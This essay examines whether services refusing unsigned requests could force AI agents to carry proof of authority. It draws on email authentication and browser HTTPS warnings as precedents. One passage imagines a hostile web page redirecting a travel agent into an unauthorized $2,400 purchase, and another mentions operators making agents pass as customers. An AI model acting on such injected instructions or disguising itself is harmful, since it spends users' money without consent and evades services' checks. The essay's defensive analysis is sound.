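# Whether services that refuse unsigned requests could make AI agent authorization mandatory

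## What receiver-side refusal means for AI agents

An AI agent is software that takes a task in ordinary language and carries out the steps itself, including steps on other companies' websites, such as booking a room, paying for it, or changing account details. Those companies did not choose the agent and often know nothing about it. Engineers have drafted protocols that let an agent sign its requests and show whose authority it has, but no general law requires anyone to use them, so their spread may depend on the companies that agents contact. Receiver-side refusal means that the recipient of a message, page, route or request rejects it, or warns against it, because it lacks a valid proof. Parts of the internet already work this way, but it is much less clear whether the same pressure could make agents carry proof of their authority.

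Suppose a traveller has a flight on Wednesday and her meeting moves to Friday. She tells an assistant on her phone to move the flight to Thursday and spend no more than $150 on the change. A few seconds later, the airline's server receives a request to change her booking. The traveller is the user, the person for whom the agent acts, and the assistant is the agent. The operator is the company that runs the assistant and would hold any key the assistant signs with. The airline is the receiver, because its server checks the request. The operator is also the sender, because it would have to supply the proof, even though the user prompted the request. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses, describes nearly the same situation.

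The server has to change the booking or refuse, and it may have very little information on which to decide. In Travel Weekly's *AGENTIC AI TURNS SEARCHES TO SALES*, a reporter describes watching an agent choose a Southwest flight, pause for approval, and pay with the card on file in the reporter's frequent-flyer account. Loosemore points out that when an agent works inside a customer's session like this, the service may receive the same cookies, account identity and device signals as it would from the customer. A valid login is evidence that someone controls the account, but it doesn't prove that a human pressed the button or that the traveller agreed to this particular change.

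United Airlines' revised contract of 11 November 2026 bars AI agents from making, modifying or servicing a ticket, Rijo (2026) reports in *United bans AI agents from buying its tickets, seats and upgrades*. The ban applies even when the traveller watches the assistant work and agrees to every step, and United says it will cancel such reservations without notice. In its public statement, United (2026) argued that sharing passwords with assistants exposes customers' sensitive information and that the assistants may make unintended purchases.

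United's terms require written permission for AI agents, according to Southern (2026), in *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*. United's statement offers no way to restore access through a signature or other technical proof. Without written permission, an agent that can prove what the traveller wants is therefore barred just like one that can't. Refusal can push operators towards proof only if the proof affects whether they get access, so this ban gives them no reason to sign requests and may give some a reason to make their agents look like the customer.

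### What a signature settles

A digital signature is a string of bits that software computes from a message and a secret number, the private key. The operator keeps the private key and publishes a matching public key. The private key is used to sign and the public key to verify, according to *digital signature*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute. In the airline case, the operator's software would sign chosen parts of the request and attach the signature. The airline's server would fetch the operator's public key and use it to check the signature. If the signature is valid, somebody who holds the private key signed the request, and nobody has changed the signed parts since. The airline can also keep the signature and show it to a third party as evidence of who produced it, as *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023) describes. This would matter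 if the operator later denied sending the request. A signature does not conceal the message, so keeping the contents secret requires encryption.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) applies this to agents. Meunier and Major, engineers at Cloudflare and Google, are writing Web Bot Auth, the draft internet standard for signed automated web requests.

Authentication establishes who sent a request, while authorization establishes that the sender was permitted to take the action. People confuse the two because, on an ordinary login page, whoever types the password is normally entitled to change the booking. An agent's request, however, can be authenticated without being authorized. If the assistant misreads its instructions, or a hostile web page gives it new ones, it might ask the airline to cancel the ticket and buy a business-class seat for $2,400. The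 signature would be valid because the operator did send the request, even though the traveller never allowed it. Meunier and Major acknowledge that a valid signature in their protocol proves only that someone holding a key published at a certain web address signed the message. It doesn't establish that the agent is benign or that the request is authorized.

Delegation, a user's grant of limited authority to an agent, could close the gap if the receiver can check it. The traveller's grant might allow this operator's agent to change this one booking, at a cost of up to $150, until midnight. The server would then compare the request with the grant and refuse the business-class seat. Loosemore separates the two checks as "Who sent this?" and "What did the person allow?", and attaches to the first the rule "No signature, no entry." A signed agent action carries at least the operator's signature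 and, in the fuller designs, proof of the user's delegation. Meunier and Major leave delegation out of their draft.

If services refused every unsigned request from an agent, they would make authentication mandatory, but they still wouldn't know what users had allowed their agents to do. To make authorization mandatory, they would also have to refuse requests that have a valid signature but no grant of permission from the user. Some actions may be impossible to delegate. United notes that flight check-in requires a human to acknowledge that the bags contain no banned substances such as explosives. If the passenger must make that declaration herself, she can't authorize an agent to make it for her.

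### Valid, missing and failed proof

When a receiver checks any kind of proof, the result can be valid, missing or failed. Proof is valid when the signature matches the request and the key belongs to the address that the request names. It is missing when the sender has signed or published nothing. It fails when a signature or record exists but contradicts what the receiver sees, for instance because somebody altered the request in transit or signed it with the wrong key.

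A server may receive a signature but be unable to fetch the key needed to check it, perhaps because the operator's website is down. Meunier and Major label this outcome "unverified" rather than "invalid", and recommend that the site put the request through its existing bot filtering. A receiver that refuses requests without proof would probably have to be stricter, because otherwise any operator could avoid proper signing by attaching a signature that points to a dead address.

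Refusing requests with failed proof is a much weaker rule than refusing requests with no proof. If an airline rejects only failed signatures, the rule doesn't affect an operator that never signs. A fraudster who imitates a well-known assistant is caught if he attaches a bad signature, so he does better to attach none. An honest operator that starts signing takes on a new risk, because an expired key or an intermediary that rewrites a signed header can make the airline reject a request it would have accepted unsigned. The rule does protect signed requests against tampering, but it gives operators no incentive to start signing, or even slightly discourages it.

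If the airline also refuses requests that lack proof, an operator that omits it loses out. But so does everyone else who has not yet adopted the protocol, which at the start is nearly everyone. Meunier and Major observe that most web requests carry no signature, and that its absence does not show that a request is automated, human or evasive. The traveller's own browser doesn't sign its requests, so an airline that refused all unsigned requests would turn away its passengers. It needs to refuse only unsigned agents, which means it must first recognise them. Loosemore plans for a future in which many agents are practically indistinguishable from people.

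The draft allows a server to answer an unsigned request with the status code 403, "Forbidden", and use a header to request a signature. An agent with a key can then sign the request and try again. A person using an ordinary browser has no key and would be blocked, so the server can't safely send that response to everyone.

### When signing becomes effectively mandatory

Signing is effectively mandatory for a sender when no law requires it but the sender would lose access it needs by not signing. In principle, one could test this by having a single operator stop signing while holding everything else fixed.

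Its requests then have to fail because they are no longer signed, so the same requests would succeed with a signature. United's ban does not meet this condition, since signing would not help. The operator also has to lose the access itself, not just some convenience in using it, and have no tolerable alternative, such as another airline, a travel agency's site, or passing as the customer. An operator can do without one small hotel, but it cannot sell a travel assistant that is unable to change bookings at any large airline.

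Signing might be unavoidable for agents that spend money but optional for agents that compare fares. In borderline cases, whether agents can do without the services that refuse unsigned requests is a matter of judgement. They probably cannot if operators that would rather not sign do so anyway, and those that still refuse to sign give up the task.

Giving signed agents an advantage is weaker than refusing unsigned ones. Bain's *is the airline industry ready for agent led bookings* reports that when the consultancy tried out agents on travel sites, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to separate people from software), two-factor authentication and identity challenges frequently interrupted the automated steps. A site could spare signed agents some of those challenges, and many operators might sign for that reason alone. But unsigned agents could still get through, slowly, with their users solving the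 puzzles. If the challenges become so hard that no unsigned agent ever completes a booking, the site is refusing them regardless of its stated policy, so refusal is best measured by how many bookings unsigned agents complete.

The receiver could also be a content delivery network, a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai that sits in front of many websites and filters their traffic. Meunier and Major allow a proxy in front of the site to check the signature. If one such company changed its default, it could alter what an unsigned agent loses across a great many sites at once, which no airline can do by itself.

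Earlier papers discussed this kind of pressure from receivers. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposed that large corporations could push for identifiers by reducing or avoiding dealings with AI systems that lack them. It compared the inspection software to browsers that warn about insecure websites. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) still included how counterparties could encourage or enforce the use of IDs among its open research questions.

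*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that some counterparties may refuse agents that seem unable to cover damages, but that market pressure will not secure adoption without legal duties. Part of its argument concerns people who never chose to deal with an AI, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle. That part has little force here, because an airline can always examine a request before acting on it. Another part concerns agents that lie about their identity. Signatures help against agents that use someone else's name, but only if the receiver also refuses unsigned requests, and they do nothing about an operator that abandons one web address and sets up another. The hardest point to answer is that many companies may prefer not to check, because checks cost money, slow transactions down, and drive away business from agents unwilling to identify themselves. An airline that refuses unsigned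 agents on its own may just lose the sale to a rival.

### Who checks whom in the three earlier cases

Receivers have faced that problem before, in email, on the web and in internet routing. A mailbox provider such as Gmail checks whether an email comes from the domain it names, using signatures and published records that the sender has to supply.

In HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, the browser checks the website's certificate. Although the browser sends the first request, it counts as the receiver because it does the checking, and the website is under pressure to supply proof. With agents, the roles are reversed, and the visiting software is under pressure to supply proof to the website.

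Networks announce to one another which blocks of internet addresses they can deliver traffic to. A network that uses route origin validation compares each announcement with a record that the holder of those addresses has signed, and drops announcements that contradict it. If the holder has signed no record, the announcement normally passes. Routing has not moved beyond this weaker rule, whereas the big mailbox providers and the browsers went on to act against missing proof as well.

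## How mailbox providers came to refuse unauthenticated bulk mail

When the airline emails the traveller to confirm her new flight, the airline is the sender and the company that runs her mailbox is the receiver. Her mail program shows bookings@airline.example in the From line. Email's basic protocol dates from the 1980s and lets anyone write any address there, so a fraudster who wants her card number can write the same one. Engineers later added three protocols that let a mailbox provider check the address. For years senders could ignore these protocols without losing much, but in 2024 the largest providers began to refuse unauthenticated bulk mail.

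### One message, three checks

An email has two sender addresses. Mail servers use the envelope address when they transfer the message, and the recipient sees the address in the From line.

Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the airline uses the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of domain names, to publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. When a server delivers a message, the traveller's provider looks up the list for the domain in the envelope address and checks whether the server is on it. Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Matrix to Metrics* that SPF does not verify the address in the From line, which is the one the traveller reads.

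The airline's server also signs the message using DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM). The signature names a domain and covers the body and some of the headers. The provider fetches that domain's public key from DNS and uses it to check the signature.

A fraudster can pass both SPF and DKIM while forging the From line. He registers a domain, lists his server in its SPF record, signs with his own key, and writes bookings@airline.example in the From line. The third protocol, DMARC, catches him because it requires alignment, so the domain in the From line must match a domain that passed either SPF or DKIM. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current standard, illustrates the usual, relaxed form of the match. Mail from news.example.com aligns with a signature from foo.example.com, because both names belong to example.com, but not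 with one from foo.example.net.

The airline's DMARC record also sets a policy for mail that uses its domain and fails the check. With "none", the airline states no preference. With "quarantine", it marks the mail as suspicious, and receivers typically put it in the spam folder. With "reject", it declares the use of its name invalid, and receivers can refuse the message. The record can also give an address for regular reports on who sends mail in the airline's name. Large companies often overlook a server or contractor that sends mail for them, so domain owners usually start at "none" and read the reports, sometimes for many months, before choosing a stricter policy.

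Under the DMARC standard, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes, the receiver may ignore the domain's policy and make the final decision on how to handle a message. If the domain in the From line has no DMARC record, the receiver must not apply DMARC at all. The standard therefore addresses failed checks but not missing records, so any penalty for publishing no record had to come from the mailbox providers.

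### Adoption before the rules

SPF, the oldest and simplest of the three, spread fairly well on its own. According to *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), its share among the million most popular domains rose from 36.7% in 2014 to 60.2% in 2023, although the counts in between fluctuate and come from different lists. DMARC spread much less. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) reports that about 5% of the top million domains had a DMARC record in 2017. A 2022 scan in *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) found records on 3% of domain names, about half of them with the policy "none".

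Authentication looks more widespread when measured by messages than by domains, because a small number of large senders produce much of the world's mail. Firstpost's *Google says its getting the better of spam and phishing mails* reports early figures from Google. Only about 80,000 domains then had DMARC policies that let Google reject forgeries, but 76.9% of the mail arriving at Gmail carried a DKIM signature and 89.1% came from servers that SPF could authenticate. Google could therefore consider refusing mail without SPF or DKIM long before most domain owners had heard of DMARC.

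*Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) reports that in business mail from 2020 and 2021, less than half of the clean messages passed DMARC, while 10.4% of the phishing messages did. A company that refused everything without a full DMARC pass would have lost most of its legitimate mail. A missing pass was weak evidence of fraud, so receivers had little reason to act on it, and senders had little reason to supply one.

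Governments could break this deadlock among the senders they controlled. In 2017 the US directive BOD 18-01 ordered civilian federal agencies to adopt SPF, DKIM and DMARC within a year and to move to a DMARC policy of "reject". DMARC adoption among those agencies rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months, and later passed 99%, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026). This did not require receivers to refuse unauthenticated mail. But the government was ordering its own agencies, and no authority could give the same order to every shop, school and newsletter that sends email.

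### The rules of 2024 and 2025

On 3 October 2023 Google announced that it would require bulk senders to authenticate their mail by February 2024, according to National Law Review's *Google Announces New Requirements for Bulk Email Senders to Gmail*. Yahoo set the same month for similar rules. The providers made DMARC a condition for bulk mail more than two years before it joined the IETF's standards track on 20 May 2026, according to *IETF publishes updated DMARC specification* (2026).

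Google's *Email sender guidelines* require everyone who sends mail to personal Gmail accounts to use SPF or DKIM. Anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day needs both, along with a From line that aligns with SPF or DKIM and a DMARC record, whose policy may be "none". The guidelines also set conditions that have little to do with identity, including one-click unsubscribe for marketing mail and a spam complaint rate below 0.3%.

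Companies can't avoid Gmail's 5,000-message threshold by spreading their mail over subdomains. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* explains that Gmail adds up all messages sent from the same primary domain within 24 hours. A domain that reaches the threshold once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. Yahoo's published details included no such number, according to DigiCert's *New policies aim to reduce the amount of unwanted messages*, although Länge and colleagues describe the threshold as common to both companies.

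Google enforced its rules in stages. According to the schedule it described in May 2024, bulk senders that broke the rules that spring first got temporary errors on a small portion of the offending messages. A temporary error delays the message, since mail servers normally try again, and the error code identifies the missing requirement. Google planned to start rejecting such mail gradually in April 2024 and to enforce the DMARC record requirement no earlier than June. According to its current FAQ, Google has been "ramping up its enforcement" since November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections. Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) dates this announcement to 3 November and notes that the requirements had not changed.

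Google's penalties depend on which authentication requirement a bulk sender fails. Google may delay a message, send it to spam or reject it if it lacks SPF and DKIM, or if it lacks alignment. For a missing DMARC record, the FAQ's table of penalties lists only the loss of Google's help with delivery problems. The same page includes an error code for slowing such mail down, but none for blocking it. The DMARC requirement, which gets most of the attention, therefore carries a lighter penalty than the SPF and DKIM requirements.

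Microsoft followed on 5 May 2025 with requirements for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer services, such as Outlook.com. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* states that both SPF and DKIM must pass and that the domain must have a DMARC record. This is stricter than DMARC itself, which requires only one aligned pass. A support answer on a Microsoft site describes a case in which Outlook.com rejected a company's mail that had passed SPF and DMARC but failed DKIM.

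According to Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails*, Microsoft decided to reject unauthenticated bulk mail outright, partly to "remove any confusion on why a message was in the junk folder". Senders rarely learn that their mail has gone to junk, whereas a rejection comes back with a reason. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* still describes sending mail to the junk folder first and rejecting it if the problem persists.

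### What changed, and where senders stopped

Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, citing Forbes, reports Google's figures on the effect: a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, 265 billion fewer such messages in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders following good security practice. If the 65% and the 265 billion describe the same comparison, unauthenticated messages to Gmail fell from about 408 billion a year to about 143 billion, which is still some 390 million a day.

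These are one company's counts of its own traffic, and they measure authentication, not safety. The total falls by the same amount whether a shop or a spammer starts signing its mail. In another post, *Email scams surge over the holiday*, Google wrote that users had reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier. It credited several new security features, so the figure doesn't show how much the sender rules contributed.

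There is better evidence that the rules changed what senders did. Valimail, which sells authentication services, saw 2.5 million domains publish new authentication records in the first sixty days of 2024. Among the top 1.8 million domains, the share with a valid DMARC record rose from 29.1% in 2023 to 47.7% in 2025 and 52.1% in early 2026, according to EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026). Between 2023 and 2025, the period when the rules arrived, the share grew by more than nine percentage points a year. If the 2017 figure of about 5% is roughly comparable, the share had been growing by about four points a year before then, and growth has since returned to about that rate.

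Senders also cite the rules as a reason for authenticating their mail. MediaPost's *Discovering DMARC* describes an EasyDMARC survey in which 77% of senders who had adopted DMARC in the previous year said Google and Yahoo had influenced them, directly or indirectly. In a survey by the mailing company Mailgun, 49.5% of the senders who knew about the requirements had changed something in response, and 79% of those had updated their authentication. Both companies sell email services and surveyed people already interested in the subject, so the percentages are probably somewhat too high.

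Many senders did only what the rules required. In *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, Berezin used daily DNS scans going back to 2016 and found a visible step in DMARC adoption after the 2024 rules. He also found that the most common record, on 58,064 domains, contains only the version number and the policy "none". It has no address for reports, so the owners of these domains neither ask receivers to act on forgeries nor learn about them.

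Other counts from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree, except for the one in Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*. Chenard runs an email security business. EasyDMARC and DMARCguard, which published *Email Authentication 2026* (2026), are also email security businesses. Länge and colleagues are academics at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology.

| Measurement | Domains | Date | With a DMARC record | Of those, stricter than "none" |
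|---|---|---|---|---|
| Länge and colleagues | top 100,000 | April 2025 | 55.6% | 49% |
| EasyDMARC | top 1.8 million | early 2026 | 52.1% | 44% |
| DMARCguard | 5.5 million | February 2026 | 30.4% | 42% |
| Berezin | top million | July 2026 | 46% | 47% |
| Chenard | 99,300 of the top 100,000 | August 2026 | 58.1% | 64% |

Part of Chenard's higher figure probably comes from definitions. Länge and colleagues count a domain as unprotected if its policy for subdomains is "none", even when the main policy is "reject", because a forger can invent a subdomain. Berezin leaves out domains that apply a strict policy to only some of their mail. The less popular domains in the widest scan are much less likely to have a DMARC record. Particular industries can do even worse. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) reports that 60% of 129 French maritime organisations had no DMARC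 record or one set to "none" in March 2026.

"None" is the recommended starting policy, so using it is not always a sign of neglect. But Länge and colleagues followed their domains daily for eight months, and 89% never changed their configuration. Of those that adopted DMARC in that period, 63% began with a setting that gave recipients no protection, and half of these left out the reporting address that would help them move to a stricter policy. Sean Kamath, who runs mail servers for his family, explained in a comment under Berezin's article why he hesitates to adopt a stricter policy. He already struggles to get his mail into Gmail and Hotmail, fears that the change would make this worse, and has no time to process the reports.

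The share of DMARC records with the policy "none" has fallen. Länge and colleagues cite an earlier finding that it was almost 75% in 2021, and most of the recent counts put it at roughly half. However, Berezin found that the enforcing share fell by 0.44 percentage points in the month before his snapshot. BOD 18-01 required US agencies to use "reject", while Google and Yahoo required only a record and accepted "none", and a great many senders went no further.

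The gap may matter less at Gmail than these counts suggest, because Gmail requires alignment from bulk senders whatever policy they publish. Bulk mail forged in a large company's name should fail that test even if the company's published policy is "none". Other receivers can rely only on the published policy and their own filters.

### Why a few providers could impose this

An airline that refuses unsigned agents may lose the sale to a rival. A mailbox provider is in a stronger position, because a shop that wants to reach a Gmail user has to deliver to Gmail. Google says Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users, and hardly any business that emails the public could do without them.

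Berezin found that 44.6% of the domains in his sample that receive mail ran their own mail server in 2016, and only 22.4% did by July 2026. Google and Microsoft together handled incoming mail for 38.6% of them. That share is a poor measure of the providers' power over senders because it mostly counts organisations that rent their mail service. The pressure on senders comes from consumer mailboxes, since Google's sender rules cover personal Gmail accounts but not mail that arrives at Google Workspace, its service for organisations.

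Refusing mail still carries a risk, since users whose receipts and tickets disappear may blame the provider. Gmail and Yahoo probably reduced that risk by introducing much the same requirements in the same month. If Gmail alone had started rejecting a retailer's messages, the retailer could have pointed out that Yahoo still accepted them and told its customers to complain to Google. With both providers making these demands, the obvious explanation for missing mail was the retailer's own configuration. The joint date also made the work more worthwhile for senders, because one set of changes satisfied both providers (a later section discusses the general problem of who moves first).

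Many senders didn't have to do the technical work alone. Shops and charities often send newsletters through a mailing company, which runs the servers and can sign mail for thousands of customers. The rules gave these companies a direct interest in their customers' settings, and dmarcian, a firm that helps organisations deploy DMARC, describes them building SPF, DKIM signing and DMARC advice into customer sign-up. Google's guidelines also make mailing companies responsible for their clients' sending practices. But the customer owns the domain and often has to add the DNS records itself, which may help to explain why so many owners copied the shortest record that met the rules.

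Chenard's data fits the idea that a large intermediary makes adoption easier. After he adjusted for popularity, 89.4% of the domains that use Microsoft 365 for incoming mail and 80.6% of those on Google Workspace had a DMARC record, compared with 58.1% of all the domains he observed. He warns against reading this as cause and effect, and organisations that pay for such services may well have better technical staff.

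Finally, the requirement was modest and easy to check. Most mail at Gmail already carried some form of authentication. Every message must name a domain in its From line, so a provider can count each domain's messages and identify the domains that provide no authentication. It doesn't have to determine whether a person or a program wrote a message.

### What the rules left exposed

A fraudster can register airl1ne.example, set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC for it correctly, and write to the traveller from there. His mail passes all three checks because he controls the domain. He can also put the airline's name in the display name, the free text that many mail programs show in place of the address. Herr and Levine place both tricks outside DMARC's scope, and add that a pass implies no judgement about the message or the domain's owner. Some phishing mail passed DMARC in 2020 and 2021, so attackers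 had learned to authenticate well before anyone required it. Receivers still need spam filters and complaint rates to decide whether to deliver an authenticated sender's mail.

Low-volume fraud faces weaker authentication requirements than bulk mail. For senders of fewer than 5,000 messages a day, Google's guidelines require SPF or DKIM but don't list alignment. Someone who sends forty forged invoices can meet the general rule with his own domain and put a supplier's address in the From line. How the provider handles the invoices then depends on the supplier's DMARC policy. If that policy is "none" or the supplier hasn't published one, only the provider's ordinary filtering protects the recipient. Such invoices are also likely to go to a company's accounts department, and Google's sender rules don't cover the inboxes it hosts for companies.

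The line between bulk and other senders is easy to justify, because bulk mail makes up most of the volume and a club secretary with a home-made mail server can't be expected to debug DNS records. But it means the rules most constrain senders whose names many people see, and do less to stop careful attacks aimed at a few people.

Legitimate mail can also fail authentication. Suppose the traveller gave the airline her old university address, which forwards everything to Gmail. The message reaches Gmail from the university's server, which is not on the airline's SPF list, so SPF fails unless the university rewrites the envelope address. The DKIM signature usually stays valid after plain forwarding, but mailing lists often break it by adding a footer or a tag in the subject line.

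If the author's domain has the policy "reject", a receiver that strictly follows it refuses the list's copy of the message. The list software may then wrongly conclude that the subscriber's mailbox no longer works and unsubscribe them. For this reason, the IETF standard forbids receivers from rejecting mail solely because of a "reject" policy, and advises domains whose users post to mailing lists not to publish one. According to the standard, few receivers take such precautions, and its advice is unlikely to change this.

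List operators have adapted by replacing the author's address in the From line with the list's own, so that the message aligns with the list's domain. Recipients then do not see the author's address, although the system is meant to tell them who wrote to them. Google exempts forwarded and list mail from its alignment requirement. In May 2024 it still required such mail to carry headers from the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), a protocol in which each intermediary records which checks the message had passed when it arrived. Google's current FAQ no longer mentions that requirement. According to the IETF, neither ARC nor any other technical fix has come into wide use after a decade of attempts.

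## How browsers came to warn against sites without HTTPS

When the traveller opens the airline's website over hotel wifi using HTTP, the web's original protocol, whoever controls the wifi can read her booking reference, alter the page, or send her a different one. HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, prevents this. Netscape introduced it in the mid-1990s, but for about two decades browsers gave no warning when they opened sites without it. Google's Chrome browser didn't start asking all its users for permission before opening such sites until October 2026, when almost all browsing already used HTTPS.

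### What a certificate proves

To offer HTTPS, the airline needs a certificate, a file that ties its domain name to a public key. A certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust for this purpose, signs the file. In the most basic procedure, domain validation, the authority checks only that the airline controls the domain, for example by asking it to place a particular file on the website. Each browser relies on a list of authorities' root certificates. An authority normally uses its root to sign intermediate certificates, and uses those to sign websites' certificates. The browser follows the signatures from the airline's certificate up to a root on its list.

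If the check succeeds, nobody on the network can read the traffic or change it unnoticed, and the browser has confirmed that it is connected to the domain in the address bar. Felt, Barnes and colleagues stress in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* that this protects only against attackers on the network. A website with a valid certificate can still have security holes.

When the proof is missing or fails, a browser can put a label in the address bar, show a warning that the user may dismiss, withhold features such as the visitor's location, or refuse to open the page. For most of the web's history, browsers warned only about failed proof, so a site with an expired certificate triggered a warning while a site that had never had a certificate opened normally. Many owners who adopted HTTPS made mistakes. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) cites research from 2013 which found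 that only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were configured correctly. Owners let about a fifth of trusted certificates expire before renewing them.

### From a third of page loads to nearly all

Around 30–45% of Chrome page loads used HTTPS in 2015, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). Aas and colleagues report that the five largest certificate authorities that year charged an average of $178 for a one-year certificate covering a single domain name. The site's administrator also had to generate a key, prove control of the domain, and install the certificate by hand. Installation alone often took more than an hour, and the administrator had to repeat the whole process when the certificate expired.

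Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority run by the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), began offering free certificates to the public on 3 December 2015. A program on the airline's server requests a certificate, receives a challenge, places the answer on the website, and installs the certificate once Let's Encrypt has checked the answer. The certificates last only 90 days, so few owners would want to renew them by hand. By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names. ISRG (2025) reports that it serves 762 million websites, up from 492 million a year earlier.

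Browser makers began to act against sites without HTTPS at about the same time. In April 2016, Chrome stopped giving HTTP pages the visitor's location. Chrome and Firefox also limited service workers, scripts that can make a website work offline, to HTTPS pages. In early 2017, both browsers started warning people not to enter passwords or card numbers on HTTP pages. Neowin's *Chrome 68 will mark HTTP websites as "not secure"* recounts that Chrome then labelled HTTP pages "Not secure" when the user entered any data. From July 2018, Chrome labelled every HTTP page this way.

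The shares for 2016 and 2018 below come from Google's *A milestone for Chrome security*, and the others from Thompson and colleagues.

| Date | Chrome's treatment of HTTP pages | Chrome traffic using HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | No warning | 30–45% |
| September 2016 | Location withheld, labels announced | 42% on Android, 67% on ChromeOS |
| July 2018 | "Not secure" label on every page | 76% on Android, 85% on ChromeOS |
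| Around 2020 | Same label | 95–99% |
| October 2025 | Same label, permission prompt announced | 95% on Windows; 98% without private sites |

After 2020 the share hardly moved. ISRG's *10 years* (2025) uses Firefox data and finds the same plateau at a lower level, around 80% worldwide and close to 95% in the United States. ISRG suspects that much of the remaining HTTP traffic goes to organisations' internal sites. Chrome's data fit that explanation. On Linux, HTTPS accounts for 84% of page loads, but nearly 97% when Thompson and colleagues exclude private sites.

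HTTPS adoption looks higher when measured by page loads than by websites, because a few large sites account for many of the loads. In February 2017, Felt and colleagues found that more than half of desktop browsing used HTTPS, but of roughly a million popular sites, 40% offered it and only 10% sent visitors to it by default. Browsing habits also affect the share of page loads that use HTTPS. Someone who opens nine HTTP results from a Google search in separate tabs loads one page in ten over HTTPS, while someone who returns to Google's encrypted results page after reading each one loads about half over HTTPS, even though both read the same pages.

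### What drove the rise

Small sites seem to have moved to HTTPS mostly because it became free and their hosting companies set it up for them. Mirian, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, scanned the million most popular sites in August 2017. Of the top 10,000, 60% supported HTTPS, compared with 45% of the rest. A site's hosting company helped predict whether it supported HTTPS, but its age was almost no help. Among the less popular sites, the rate of support was 80.6% at Cloudflare, 23.8% at GoDaddy, and 25.4% for sites that ran their own servers.

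Mirian and colleagues opened accounts with eight providers to see what a small customer would face. Cloudflare switched HTTPS on automatically at no charge. GoDaddy's cheapest website builder didn't offer it, and a certificate could cost $75 on another GoDaddy plan. Owners who choose Cloudflare may already care more about security, so differences between customers, rather than defaults, probably explain some of the gap. But *How to bring HTTPS to the masses*, a study of Let's Encrypt's first year, also attributes 68% of the growth in its use to hosting companies.

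Price mattered to small sites as well. Let's Encrypt, which offers free certificates, had issued 17% of the certificates on less popular sites and 4% of those on the top 10,000. Among sites that switched certificate authority, 29% of the less popular ones moved to Let's Encrypt, compared with 7.7% of the popular ones.

Free certificates explain much less of the rise in page loads. A bill for $178 is negligible for a company the size of an airline. In 2019 Let's Encrypt had more valid certificates than all other authorities combined, but Aas and colleagues report that they secured less than 4% of new HTTPS connections in the test version of Firefox. Three quarters of the Let's Encrypt users that had stayed among the top million sites since 2015 had previously used HTTPS with a certificate from another authority.

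The large sites had other reasons to switch. Some switched after the public learned how widely governments and network companies were monitoring and tampering with web traffic. Among 100 top sites outside Google that Felt and colleagues followed, the share using HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44% in the year to February 2017. The researchers attribute the rise to public demand and to the sites' wish to use features such as service workers, which browsers had restricted to HTTPS. This explanation is an informed judgement that they did not test, and most of them worked for the companies that had imposed the restriction.

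Search ranking probably contributed little to HTTPS adoption. Google had counted HTTPS in a site's favour since August 2014, but only as "a very lightweight signal", and a year later most page loads still used HTTP. Felt and colleagues write only that the ranking boost encourages adoption "in theory".

The effect of the "Not secure" label is harder to judge. When Google announced the full label in February 2018, in *A secure web is here to stay*, HTTPS already protected over 68% of Chrome traffic on Android and Windows. On Android, the share rose by 34 percentage points in the two years or so before the full label arrived, leaving at most 24 points to gain afterwards. These figures show no acceleration, although growth has to slow as the share nears 100%. Felt and colleagues predicted in early 2017 that nearly all top websites would use HTTPS within a year and a half. By July 2018, 83 of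 the top 100 used it by default, slightly short of that forecast.

Google had announced the plan almost two years ahead, so site owners could avoid the label by switching to HTTPS before it appeared. The label may have worked mainly as a deadline for them. Free certificates made that deadline easier to defend, because it would have been hard to justify labelling a village choir's website insecure if a certificate had cost $178 a year.

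### Asking before the connection

The label didn't warn people about insecure redirects, and wider adoption of HTTPS could not fix this. If the traveller types the airline's address and her browser tries HTTP first, the airline's server may immediately redirect it to the HTTPS site. An attacker on the hotel wifi can answer that first request instead and send her somewhere else. She never sees the label on the redirect, because the browser doesn't display that page. In *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) add that people often overlook the label and that it appears only after the connection has exposed their data.

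In 2022 Chrome added an optional setting called "Always Use Secure Connections". With the setting on, Chrome tries HTTPS first and asks the user before it falls back to HTTP. In 2025 Google tested this as the default on public sites for a small percentage of Chrome 141 users. Thompson and colleagues report that warnings appeared on well under 3% of navigations. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three.

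Google planned to turn the setting on first for the more than one billion people who had chosen Chrome's Enhanced Safe Browsing mode, starting in April 2026. On 21 October 2026, it announced that it had extended the setting to all users by default. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in the early data, nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warning in a given week and fewer than 1% saw three or more. Google says no other browser has made this the default. Safari, Firefox and Edge offer similar optional warnings.

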